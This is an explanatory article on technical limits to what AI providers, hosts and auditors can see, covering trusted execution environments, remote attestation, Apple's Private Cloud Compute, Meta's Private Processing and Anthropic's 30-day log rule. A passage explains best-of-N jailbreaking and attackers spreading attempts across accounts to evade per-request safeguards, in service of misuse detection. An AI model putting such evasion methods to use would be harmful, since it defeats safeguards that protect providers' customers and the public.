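# Technical limits on what providers, auditors and others can see in deployed AI systems

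## Who can see what when an AI system is used

Technical limits on visibility in AI are hardware and software that stop some party from reading, recording or keeping information that passes through an AI system. That party may be the provider (the company that offers the model as a service), the host (the company that owns and operates the computers, often a cloud firm) or an outside inspector. The information may be a customer's question, the model's numerical parameters or the contents of a test. Companies build these limits to protect privacy and trade secrets, but the limits can also make it harder to discover that someone misused a system or that a provider broke a promise.

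Without such limits a good many parties can read a prompt, probably more than most users suppose.

### The path of one prompt

Suppose a paralegal uses a contract-review app to summarise a draft settlement. The app's maker has no model of its own, so the app sends the request to OpenAI through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's. OpenAI's customer is the app maker, not the paralegal.

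The text is unencrypted on the laptop, and the app can copy it wherever its maker chooses. OpenAI's promises do not cover those copies.

The request then crosses the internet inside TLS, the encryption that web browsers use. Carriers along the way cannot read it, but they can see where it is going, when, and roughly how large it is. The request can be decrypted before it reaches OpenAI's own software. OpenAI's published list of outside firms that process customer data names Cloudflare as its content delivery network. OpenAI tells developers that when they send requests to its US or EU addresses, Cloudflare's service decrypts them in the chosen region. Cloudflare's machines therefore hold the unencrypted text of the settlement before it reaches a model.

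The company hosting an AI system may also be able to see its data. OpenAI's list names Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras as suppliers of cloud infrastructure. Cloud firms commonly use a program called a hypervisor to divide a physical computer into several virtual machines and manage the memory of each. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that, in a standard setup, the hypervisor can also read that memory. In that case, the host's administrators are kept from reading it only by their contract and their employer's discipline.

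Inside the provider's system, software needs the readable text at two points, which Anthropic's research sketch *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) identifies for the company's own service. The API server turns the prompt into tokens, the word fragments a model works on. The inference server then runs the trained model on those tokens to produce an output, a process called inference. Inference doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model itself retains no record of the prompt after it answers. Any record that remains was saved by other software. If the model calls an outside tool, the tool's operator receives whatever the call contained and keeps it under its own policy.

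By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. It keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or others from harm. According to OpenAI wording archived in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that collects companies' terms, authorised employees may open stored API data if they need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance, and so may specialised contractors. Two of the firms on OpenAI's list, TaskUs and Accenture, moderate content, and OpenAI may send such firms samples of what its models flag. If a draft settlement described an assault in enough detail to be flagged, a moderator in the Philippines might read part of it.

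Business customers can apply for zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement under which the provider discards prompts and responses once it has processed a request. A milder option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, takes customer content out of the abuse log but leaves other storage alone. Even ZDR has exceptions:

| What OpenAI may store | By default | Under ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses in the abuse-monitoring log | Up to 30 days | None, apart from the image exception below |
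| Saved answers in the Responses API, one of its main interfaces | At least 30 days | None |
| Conversations that the customer stores for later use | Until deletion | ZDR does not cover this feature, so storage may continue |
| Prompt cache (encrypted intermediate results on the GPU machine) | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours |
| Images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material | OpenAI keeps them for manual review | OpenAI keeps them for manual review |

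Zero data retention (ZDR) restricts storage, but the provider's software can still read requests. OpenAI's automated safety systems examine each request as it passes, and the customer becomes responsible for making its own users follow OpenAI's policies. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that ZDR never applied to the consumer versions of ChatGPT.

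### Promises, access rules and hard limits

Privacy statements tend to run together three things that differ a great deal in strength.

The weakest limit on what a provider can see is a promise not to look at data or not to keep it. Zero data retention (ZDR) is one example, which OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls "a clear promise". A customer can sue if the provider breaks the promise, but cannot see from outside whether the log is empty. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, after written notice, if it finds this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

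An access rule goes further because the provider's own systems enforce it, letting only certain employees open the log for certain purposes. Andrew Ng's 2024 letter *How to think about the privacy of cloud based AI* compares a company where many employees can browse customer data freely with one where a small group, in a secure environment, sees only short snippets detached from the customer's identity. The stricter rule may be enough protection against a nosy employee. But the company that enforces the rule also wrote it, so it can grant an exception without any customer knowing.

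A hard limit is one that the provider cannot lift unnoticed. A simple example is customer-managed encryption keys, where the customer holds the keys and nobody can read the stored data without them. In August 2026 OpenAI described a similar form of storage, in which prompts would be stored on OpenAI's machines but the customer would control the keys and OpenAI's staff would have no copy. *The Batch*, a newsletter on AI, pointed out in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* that if an automated system scans the data for misuse, software the provider wrote has to unlock and read the data, wherever it is stored. Keeping the keys from employees therefore doesn't keep the company's software out, and the keys protect the customer only if the customer can also find out what that software does.

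That last condition is the reason for the hardware described below. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues in the 2026 conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attested hardware give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that others can audit those guarantees. The argument seems right, though he also lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the remaining problems.

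### Who is kept from seeing what

User privacy is the most familiar reason to limit what each party can see, but the provider also needs to protect the model's weights, the parameters that training produced. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the provider. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide to deploying a model inside protected machines, sets out what each party should not be trusted with. The host should never see readable weights, model keys or decrypted memory. The customer should not see readable weights either. The model's owner gets no access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs.

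Auditors may also lack access to a model's weights, because a provider that protects the weights from thieves will not readily share them. Gloria Z leaves open whether an auditor can judge the software properly while the weights and the model's architecture stay secret.

AI developers should not see the private questions used to test their models. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests for AI models, keeps part of its question set private because a developer that had the questions could train on them, and the score would then mean little. But to test a model that runs only on the developer's service, the foundation has to send the questions there. It requires a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement from every provider it tests, so it relies on the provider's promise not to keep the questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that when Anthropic began requiring data retention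 for its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on that model.

### Sealing the computer

Encryption in transit protects data moving between machines, and encryption at rest protects data stored on a disk. OpenAI's page for business customers lists both, with TLS 1.2 or later in transit and the AES-256 cipher at rest. Neither protects data while a computer is processing it, because an ordinary processor needs unencrypted data in memory, and whoever controls the machine can read that memory. A third kind, encryption in use, is meant to protect data during processing.

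The usual way to encrypt data in use is with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates and that is designed to stop even the computer's administrator from reading or altering what runs inside. In a common design, the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The key stays in protected registers on the processor that no software, including the hypervisor, can access. The hypervisor still allocates memory and passes data to disks and networks, but the data it handles is encrypted. The term "in use" slightly overstates the protection, since the processor core still computes on readable data.

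Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single application, had little memory, and required specially written software. A confidential virtual machine runs a whole virtual computer, including its operating system, inside the TEE and encrypts its memory so that the host can't read it. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX work this way and can run existing software without a rewrite. Large models also need graphics processors, which have their own memory. NVIDIA's H100 chip has a confidential mode in which it authenticates itself and exchanges only encrypted data with the main processor. These techniques are together called confidential computing. Sealed inference applies them to AI models by running inference inside TEEs, in a system designed so that neither the provider nor the host can read prompts or responses. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is one such service.

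Isolation alone would not help the paralegal much, because a sealed machine could be running a program that copies every prompt to a disk outside. Her app needs a way to check which program is running, and it should not have to rely on the host for that information.

The hardware answers with a measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loaded. It rests on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number that changes completely if a single byte of the file changes. As the machine starts, it hashes each component before running it and folds the result into a running value:

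$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{component}))$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $R$ is the value in a protected register, and the bars mean joining the two numbers end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. The final value therefore depends on every component and on their order. If a provider adds a logging program, the final value changes, as long as the measurement covers that part of the system.

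Remote attestation carries the number to somebody far away, in a report that the chip has signed. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, a 2023 document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, set out the general architecture. For the contract-review app, one exchange could go like this:

1. The app generates a fresh random number, a nonce, and sends it to the server.
2. The chip puts the nonce, the measurement and its firmware version into a report, along with a public encryption key that the software created inside the TEE. It signs the report with a signing key that the host cannot reach.
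3. The app checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates back to the chip's manufacturer. This establishes that a genuine chip signed the report, provided nobody has stolen a signing key.
4. The app confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. The chip must then have signed after the app asked, so the host cannot be replaying an old report from a time when the machine ran honest software.
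5. The app compares the measurement with the fingerprint that the provider published for its approved software, ideally in a transparency log, a public record to which anyone can see additions and which nobody can secretly change. It also rejects firmware versions with known flaws.
6. If everything matches, the app encrypts the draft settlement with the public key from the report and sends it. Only the software inside the TEE can decrypt it.

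If any check fails, the app sends nothing. The checks come first so that the data stays with its owner until the app has verified the machine's identity.

The same protection can cover model weights as they are sent to a machine. In Anthropic's proposed design, a keyserver releases decryption keys only to a machine that passes attestation, and the weights become readable only inside a small loader program. Anthropic described this in 2025 as early research. Not every AI chip fully supported confidential computing, so Anthropic said it would rely on its hosts for the time being to secure the buildings and the hypervisor. Gloria Z points out that an auditor could also run the attestation exchange to confirm what software a provider has deployed, without seeing any prompts.

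Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show whether it deserves trust. A program that saves every prompt produces just as valid a report as one that saves none. NVIDIA's list of what a confidential virtual machine does not protect against includes a malicious software image from the model's owner, vulnerable inference code, logging by the application itself and a compromised administrator of the key service. It also includes physical attacks and side channels, which leak secrets through timing and similar traces. Researchers have broken TEEs by both routes. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs a personal AI assistant inside an Amazon TEE and verifies that it is exactly the software they chose. As designed, the assistant then sends each prompt to Anthropic's API, outside the TEE, where the hardware's protection no longer applies.

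### What accountability means

People who argue about these designs often use "accountability" to mean different things. The word covers four abilities: to detect harm, to establish afterwards what happened, to let affected people contest a decision, and to let outsiders check the provider.

A system can have some of these without the others. OpenAI's log helps with detection and with reconstructing events for 30 days, but outsiders can't use it to check OpenAI, which holds the log and decides who opens it. Attestation lets an outsider confirm which software is running, but it leaves nothing to examine after an incident unless that software kept a record. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI previewed in August 2026, the company would learn only an alert's category and severity, and a customer who wanted to contest a decision could choose to share the relevant content. The app maker could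 do this, but the paralegal, who has no contract with OpenAI, would depend on the app maker to do it for her.

There are four competing views on how to build such systems. The first is that providers should be unable to read what users send. The second is that providers must keep records they can review. The third is that machines should do the monitoring and release only safety signals, which are short alerts without the content that caused them. The fourth is that the same technology should prove to auditors that a provider complies with its obligations. People who hold these views disagree about whether the chips can withstand attack, whether outsiders can check the code running on them, whether anyone can catch serious misuse without people reading the content, and what the law requires.

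## The case for making providers unable to read what users send

A company can lose control of any data it can read. A court can order the company to hand the data over, a thief can break in, an employee can look at it, and new managers can go back on earlier promises about it. People who favour sealed inference conclude that a provider should design its systems so that it holds no readable user data.

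Some of this has already happened. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, which has forced the company to hand over 20 million user chats. In a milder example, Anthropic decided in June 2026 to require data retention for Claude Fable 5, which ended an arrangement that ARC Prize had relied on.

Apple worries at least as much about accidents. Most of the examples in *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced Apple's own sealed system, involve people doing their jobs. An engineer releases a new version of a service that accidentally logs private data. A load balancer, the machine that spreads incoming requests across servers, records thousands of prompts while somebody troubleshoots it. An administrator backs up a failing server during an outage and copies users' data too. Criminals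 then target administrators' passwords, because those passwords give them the same access.

In May 2026, Meta used the argument against its competitors when it launched Incognito Chat, a mode for talking to its AI. It wrote in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* that other apps' incognito modes "can still see the questions coming in and the answers going out". Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal, is building a chatbot called Confer on the same principle.

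Signal is a slightly misleading model for this, though, because its servers pass along encrypted messages without having to process the contents. A language model has to process readable text, and Apple accepts that this rules out complete end-to-end encryption, in which only the people at either end can decrypt a message. Sealed inference instead puts the readable text inside a machine that, if the design works, the provider's staff cannot open.

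The provider still writes the software on that machine, but attestation and a public log stop it from secretly switching to a version that saves every prompt. This is a weaker guarantee than Signal's, but much stronger than a promise not to save prompts. If ordered to produce last month's conversations, the provider should have nothing to hand over. To comply with an order to record future conversations, it would first have to list a new version in the public log.

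### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that are too complex for the model on the device. Apple first built it from its own chips and a cut-down version of the iPhone and Mac operating systems. The chips included the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that iPhones also use. Apple set five requirements for the system, and later designs have borrowed most of them.

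"Stateless computation" means that a PCC server, which Apple calls a node, uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards. The phone encrypts the request to the public keys of particular nodes. A node decrypts it, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. In case the deletion fails, the Secure Enclave creates new random keys for the node's storage at each restart and never saves the old ones, so anything that software wrote to the disk by mistake becomes unreadable. The node also periodically discards and recreates the areas of memory that handle user data.

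Apple requires "enforceable guarantees", meaning that technology rather than staff rules should enforce the system's guarantees. This requires Apple to be able to constrain and analyse every component the guarantees depend on. It is hard to predict what a load balancer might do with data during debugging, so Apple gives its load balancers no decryption keys. Each node's processor runs only code on a list signed by Apple and approved for that node. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nothing can change it while the node is running. The node also cannot compile new code while running, which blocks a common way for attackers to introduce their own programs.

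The rule against "privileged runtime access" is probably the hardest one for Apple's engineers to work under. On an ordinary cloud service, an engineer can inspect a live server by opening a remote shell, which is a command line on that server. Apple left remote shells and interactive debugging tools out of PCC, and its nodes cannot enter developer mode. The nodes also have no general-purpose logging system, and the only logs and metrics that can leave a node are ones whose structure Apple specified and audited beforehand. The rule applies even during an outage, when staff would most want an exception.

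### Making one person hard to single out

An attacker who compromised one node would still have to steer a particular journalist's requests to it in order to read them. Apple's "non-targetability" requirement is that nobody should be able to do this without attacking the whole system, which somebody would probably notice. Apple tries to meet this requirement by removing the information an attacker would need to steer requests.

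The most obvious piece of identifying information is the IP address, which every request on the internet carries and which can point to a household or an office. PCC hides it with Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP), a protocol that divides knowledge between two organisations:

1. The device encrypts its request for a gateway that the provider runs, and sends it to a relay that another company runs.
2. The relay sees the device's address but cannot decrypt the request. It removes the address and forwards the rest.
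3. The gateway decrypts the request but sees only that it came from the relay.

In a sealed system, the prompt has another layer of encryption that only the protected machine can remove, so the gateway can route the request but not read it. To steer traffic in Apple's Private Cloud Compute by IP address, an attacker would have to compromise both the relay and Apple's load balancer. The arrangement depends on Apple and the relay operator not pooling their records.

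Apple still has to turn away people who are not its customers, and an ordinary login would identify the user again. PCC uses single-use credentials based on RSA blind signatures. In the textbook version, the device picks a random token $m$ and disguises it with another random number $r$ before asking for a signature. With $N$ and $e$ as the signer's public key and $d$ as its private key, the device sends

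$$m' = m \cdot r^{e} \bmod N$$

and the signer returns

$$(m')^{d} = m^{d} \cdot r \bmod N.$$

The device divides by $r$ to get $m^{d}$, a valid signature on a token the signer has never seen. When the device later uses the token, the service can confirm that the signature is genuine but cannot work out whose request produced it.

The device also encrypts each request to a small set of nodes rather than to all of PCC. The load balancer chooses the set without knowing whose request it is. If it chose evenly, a single compromised node could decrypt a fraction $k/n$ of all requests, where $k$ is the size of the set and $n$ the number of nodes. With a hypothetical 20 nodes out of 10,000, that would be one request in 500, and the attacker could not choose which. Apple designed the selection so that auditors can test it statistically, in case an attacker controls the load balancer as well as a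 node.

The last of the five requirements, "verifiable transparency", is that researchers can inspect the software and confirm that it is the software running in production. Apple lists every release in a public transparency log, and phones check each node's attestation against it. Apple committed to publishing the program files within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if it has released a relevant update. A phone may therefore accept a release for weeks before outsiders can study it.

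### Moving onto Google's computers

Until 2026 Apple both provided and hosted PCC. In June of that year, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding requests, such as those in which a model uses tools, would run in Google's data centres. The models draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes three layers of hardware: NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in their confidential mode, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan chip, which anchors the chain of measurements.

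Google is now one of the parties that the system has to shut out. Apple's answer was to add several things to a standard confidential-computing setup:

- Confidential computing normally treats the host's software as hostile and leaves it at that. Apple also subjects the host's operating system and firmware to its rules on public inspection and privileged access, so that an attacker who gets past the chip's isolation doesn't find a remote shell waiting on the other side.
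- Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the fleet.
- Where a compromised component could leak user data, at least two independent vendors' hardware must vouch for the software.
- A separate confidential virtual machine holds the keys, away from anything that handles outside input.

Apple also keeps control of the software, and its devices trust only releases that Apple has approved. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), two engineers at Google Cloud, wrote that the platform meets Apple's goals for security, confidentiality and transparency, though neither company is a neutral judge.

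The move matters beyond Apple because hardly any AI provider makes its own server chips. If Apple can meet the five requirements on NVIDIA and Intel hardware in another company's data center, other providers have less of an excuse for not meeting them. But Apple said in June that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over a summer preview, so the earliest users didn't have all of the protections.

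### How the other systems compare

Meta's WhatsApp already encrypts messages end to end, but an AI summary of a group chat would ordinarily require sending those messages to Meta in readable form. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a sealed alternative. Its requirements closely follow Apple's and even use the same term, "non-targetability". Meta built the system with AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The content-delivery company Fastly runs the OHTTP relay, and Cloudflare keeps the log of approved software.

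Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives much more detail. The server doesn't store a conversation between messages, so the phone resends the whole history each time. Meta turned off the persistent cache of intermediate results; OpenAI may keep a similar cache for a time even under zero data retention (ZDR). Some models inside the sealed system classify what the user wrote. Meta hides the amount of traffic going to them, because a change in volume could reveal a classifier's decision.

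The same document acknowledges exceptions, including a large one. When a model looks up current information, it writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta limits queries to 100 characters each and five per prompt, and it doesn't attach the user's identity. Users can see the queries and turn the feature off. But even a short query can reveal sensitive information, such as "HIV clinic open Sunday near Leeds station".

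Meta may also see a user's IP address in some features, after the anonymous process has picked a machine. It would then know that this person was using the service but not what they wrote. Meta lets eligible researchers inspect the program files but keeps the models and the system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) private.

Incognito Chat runs on this system. The launch announcement called it "completely private", but the technical document is a better guide. According to that document, Private Processing uses different technology from end-to-end encryption and needs different security guarantees.

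Google launched its version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models for features such as Magic Cue, which makes suggestions on Pixel 10 phones, and summaries in the Recorder app. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reported that the system uses Google's own Trillium AI chips with an AMD-based TEE. The trusted machines check each other's attestation before exchanging data, according to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy*. Google's *Private AI Compute* presents running everything on "one seamless Google stack" as an advantage. That may well make the system easier to secure, but it also means that one company supplies the model, the AI chips and the data centre, which is close to the opposite of Apple's insistence on two independent vendors.

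Confer is a much smaller project and the only one of the five that started as a privacy product. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal’s founder is building a private chatbot* explains that the user's device generates and stores the key that encrypts conversations. The project is open source, and people with the right skills can check the code that is running. A journalist with no technical background would have to rely on someone else's check, as nearly everyone does with Signal.

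OpenAI's trial is the newest. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November 2026 that a few business customers were testing Private Inference. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*, from the Russian news site iXBT, describes it as confidential computing that protects prompts and responses. OpenAI pairs it with Private Safety Processing, the automated misuse check that it began rolling out in September. A diagram in OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* shows requests entering that check and the full alerts going to the customer. The project's leader said OpenAI was still acquiring confidential-computing capacity. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how Private Inference works, who was testing it, when it would launch or what it would cost. Without those details, outsiders cannot yet judge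 it against the other four.

| System | What it handles | Who should be unable to read it | Main exceptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute (2024, on Google Cloud from 2026) | Apple Intelligence requests too complex for the device | Apple, and Google where it is the host | Approved logs and metrics leave the node; Apple phased in the Google Cloud protections |
| Meta Private Processing (2025) and Incognito Chat (2026) | WhatsApp summaries and writing help; chats with Meta AI | Meta, WhatsApp and the relay | Web searches leave unencrypted; Meta sometimes sees IP addresses; models and system prompts stay private |
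| Google Private AI Compute (2025) | Some Pixel phone features | Google | One company supplies the model, the AI chips and the data centre |
| Confer | Chatbot conversations | Confer | Checking the code takes expertise |
| OpenAI Private Inference (trial, November 2026) | Business prompts and responses | OpenAI has not published the details | OpenAI has not disclosed the design |

Users of all these systems still have to trust somebody. The LessWrong essay lists hardware makers, the outside companies that run the network relays, and whoever operates the abuse monitoring. The essay still favours private AI clouds, and the list doesn't seem a good reason to reject them, because a user of an ordinary chatbot relies on most of the same companies and also on the provider's restraint.

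### Protecting the model with the same machinery

Protecting the model's weights is another motive, since the same hardware can keep a host from copying them. Anthropic gives weight security and user privacy as its two reasons for working on confidential inference.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how the technology could let a model's owner run it in a foreign data centre, or on a customer's premises, without revealing its weights. The paper also draws on a report by the research organisation RAND that defines five levels of security for weights. The top two are for models so dangerous that the owner must expect theft attempts by leading state-sponsored hackers or the most capable governments. For those levels, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, with an encryption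 key that the TEE generates and never releases. Even the company that trained the model might then have no direct access to the weights.

It is convenient to keep the decryption key in the cloud company's own key service, which can release it only to machines that pass attestation. But a thief who takes over the model owner's administrator account can edit the release policy, grant themselves access and decrypt the weights without attacking the sealed machine. Running the key service inside the TEE prevents this, but requires some difficult engineering.

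Anthropic's own sketch tries to keep the trusted part of the system very small. Software for running large models is complicated and engineers change it constantly, so a design that trusted all of it would have to review every change for leaks. Anthropic puts most of that software outside the protected area, where it handles only encrypted data. Inside is the loader, which has two jobs:

- It accepts encrypted data, decrypts it and sends it to the AI chip.
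- It runs the requested calculations on the chip and returns the results in encrypted form.

The loader looks like an AI chip to the rest of the system. It accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which signs code after several engineers have reviewed it. If the loader runs correctly, a mistake elsewhere in the inference server cannot expose the data. The loader doesn't depend on the details of any particular model, so it should rarely have to change.

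The commercial motive pays for the hardware, but it doesn't oblige providers to use it to stop themselves from reading prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat confidential data and a confidential model as independent goals, and a system can meet one without the other. In Anthropic's sketch, an API server decrypts each prompt, processes it and encrypts it again before it reaches the loader, and Anthropic deferred the question of how to secure that server. A provider could therefore fully protect its weights while its own software still read every prompt.

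Anthropic has also raised the possibility that the loader could require a signature from a safety classifier before running the model. Sealing a system and policing it are therefore more compatible than they seem, which is important to people who want monitoring to be automated.

### What providers give up

Slower responses can be a minor drawback of running a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* reports tests with NVIDIA H100 GPUs and AMD processors. Standard software ran 1.87 times slower when used unmodified inside the TEE, because the machine had to encrypt everything that passed between processor and GPU. With a prototype that handled those transfers more efficiently, models of more than 30 billion parameters took only about 1% longer to respond.

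Debugging suffers more. Meta wrote in 2025 that observing a system can conflict with the purpose of confidential computing, since a message can leak through a log line as easily as through an attack. Hui (2026), who works on WhatsApp, gave a talk on a year of running the system, and its listed topics included debugging sealed machines in production.

Meta's solution shows roughly how much visibility its engineers have lost. While a sealed machine is starting up, it can export any log, because it has no user data yet. Once it has created the key that users will encrypt to, it can export only log messages that match an approved list, and it cannot return to the start-up phase. The list is part of the measured software, so Meta cannot loosen it without changing the fingerprint that phones check. Engineers also get numerical counters and some coarse readings, such as processor use for the whole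 machine but not for any one program. Crash reports leave out any part that the software cannot match to known code, in case it contains a fragment of a user's message.

That is enough to notice that a machine is overheating or that errors have doubled, but it helps much less when a model runs smoothly and gives bad answers. If WhatsApp's summaries began to drop the word "not" from messages in Hindi, the counters would not change. An ordinary provider could look at some failed examples, but Meta would have to reproduce the fault with test messages or wait for users to send in examples.

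A provider that can't read what users send also can't use it for product research. Apple allows PCC to use personal data only to carry out the user's request, which rules out reading conversations to learn what people want or training the next model on them. This is probably bearable for Apple, which sells phones, but a company whose main product is the model gives up more.

The most serious drawback of making providers unable to read what users send is the loss of evidence. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinise an AI system when even its maker cannot see what users asked. Meta partly addresses this in its WhatsApp tools by letting users switch on reports that record what the phone sent, what came back and which software handled the request. The reports are off by default, the phone generates them only when the user asks, and they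 leave out messages that the user can no longer open. A user who expected trouble could therefore document a harmful answer, but if someone followed dangerous medical advice from an Incognito Chat and the messages had since disappeared, Meta would have no transcript to give the family, a court or its own safety team.

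## The case for keeping records that providers can review

A month after Meta launched Incognito Chat, Anthropic took the opposite approach. On 9 June 2026 it began requiring that every prompt sent to its most capable models, and every output, be stored for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the rule to what the company calls Mythos-class models. These were initially Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, which went on general sale. By November the list also included versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

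Most users noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected businesses with zero data retention (ZDR). Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned them that it overrode their existing agreements for any traffic to these models, with no opt-out. A business could keep ZDR in some workspaces, but it could use Fable 5 only in workspaces without ZDR.

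The Axios article *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its rule requiring data logs would be unpopular and would put its business at real risk, especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic still called the rule essential. This suggests that the company believes its own argument, which is some evidence for the argument but not enough to establish it.

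### Attacks that no single request reveals

The simplest example is best-of-N jailbreaking. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent, and in the best-of-N version the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations and hopes that one works. If each variation has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $N$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

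If each variation of a prohibited request has a hypothetical 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who tries 300 variations has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A system that checks each request and discards it at once can't connect these attempts, so it can block nearly all of them and still let one through. Counting blocked requests per account would catch the crudest attackers without storing any text. But an attacker can spread the variations over many accounts, and then the provider has to compare the wording of the requests, which requires keeping their text.

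Slower attacks are harder to spot because the individual steps may be innocent. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A company's own security tester might ask both questions, so the combination is only a reason to look further, which a provider can do only if it still has the earlier conversation.

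Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns on a much larger scale. In one, Russian-speaking spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They used AI to register domains, run phishing campaigns and rebuild their malware whenever a security product detected it. Registering a domain is ordinary work on its own. In other cases, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into companies and threatened to publish the data they stole. One breached a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

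In the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers also stole API keys, which are passwords that software uses to reach an AI service, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from a paying customer and look odd only when compared with that customer's normal use, so the provider needs some record of that use. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* concludes that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it isn't enough, and that detection requires storing interactions long enough to connect events across time and accounts.

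*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, relays the most direct evidence. Anthropic had seen attackers hijack a customer's account or key and use it against that customer, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. "Several" is a vague count to weigh against keeping a month of every customer's prompts, but the customers in these cases were the victims and had good reason to want the attacks detected.

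Except for one case of distillation, in which somebody trains another model on Claude's outputs, all the misuse in Anthropic's September threat report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The June rule doesn't cover these models, so businesses can still use them with ZDR. Anthropic limited the rule to its stronger models because they could do more harm if misused, and the lack of cases involving them may mean that their extra safeguards work. But if a thief steals an Opus key from a company with ZDR, Anthropic still has no history to compare the thief's requests with. In Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*, Steven Swift of the security firm Suzu Labs says 30-day storage will probably spread to older models, partly because some of them have weaker safeguards.

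### What Anthropic's staff can read

Storing prompts so that software can compare them doesn't require letting employees browse them. Anthropic places several limits on its own staff. Software enforces some of them, while others depend on the company following its procedures:

| Limit on staff | What enforces it | What Anthropic still decides |
|---|---|---|
| No employee can read stored conversations by default | Technical: access permissions | Who may change the permissions |
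| People read a conversation only through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag | Both: software raises flags, and procedure governs the path | What the software flags, and what else opens the path |
| Only a small group of approved reviewers may read | Mostly procedure | Whom to approve |
| A log records every access, and reviewers cannot suppress or change the entries | Technical | Who checks the log, and what happens to a reviewer who misbehaves |
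| The system deletes data automatically after 30 days | Technical, with exceptions | Which conversations to keep for longer |

Lutkus (2026) adds in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* that the reviewers' tools don't let them export or download what they read.

An automated flag is the usual reason for a person to read a conversation, but Anthropic's words "for example" in the second row leave room for others. Its two help pages also give different exceptions to deletion. One exempts conversations that its automated systems have flagged and those that the law requires it to keep. The other promises deletion after "at least 30 days", with exceptions for safety investigations and legal duties. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years under its general policy, and that when the article appeared,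 neither company had disclosed its specific criteria for calling something unsafe. Anthropic could therefore keep a wrongly flagged conversation for up to two years instead of one month.

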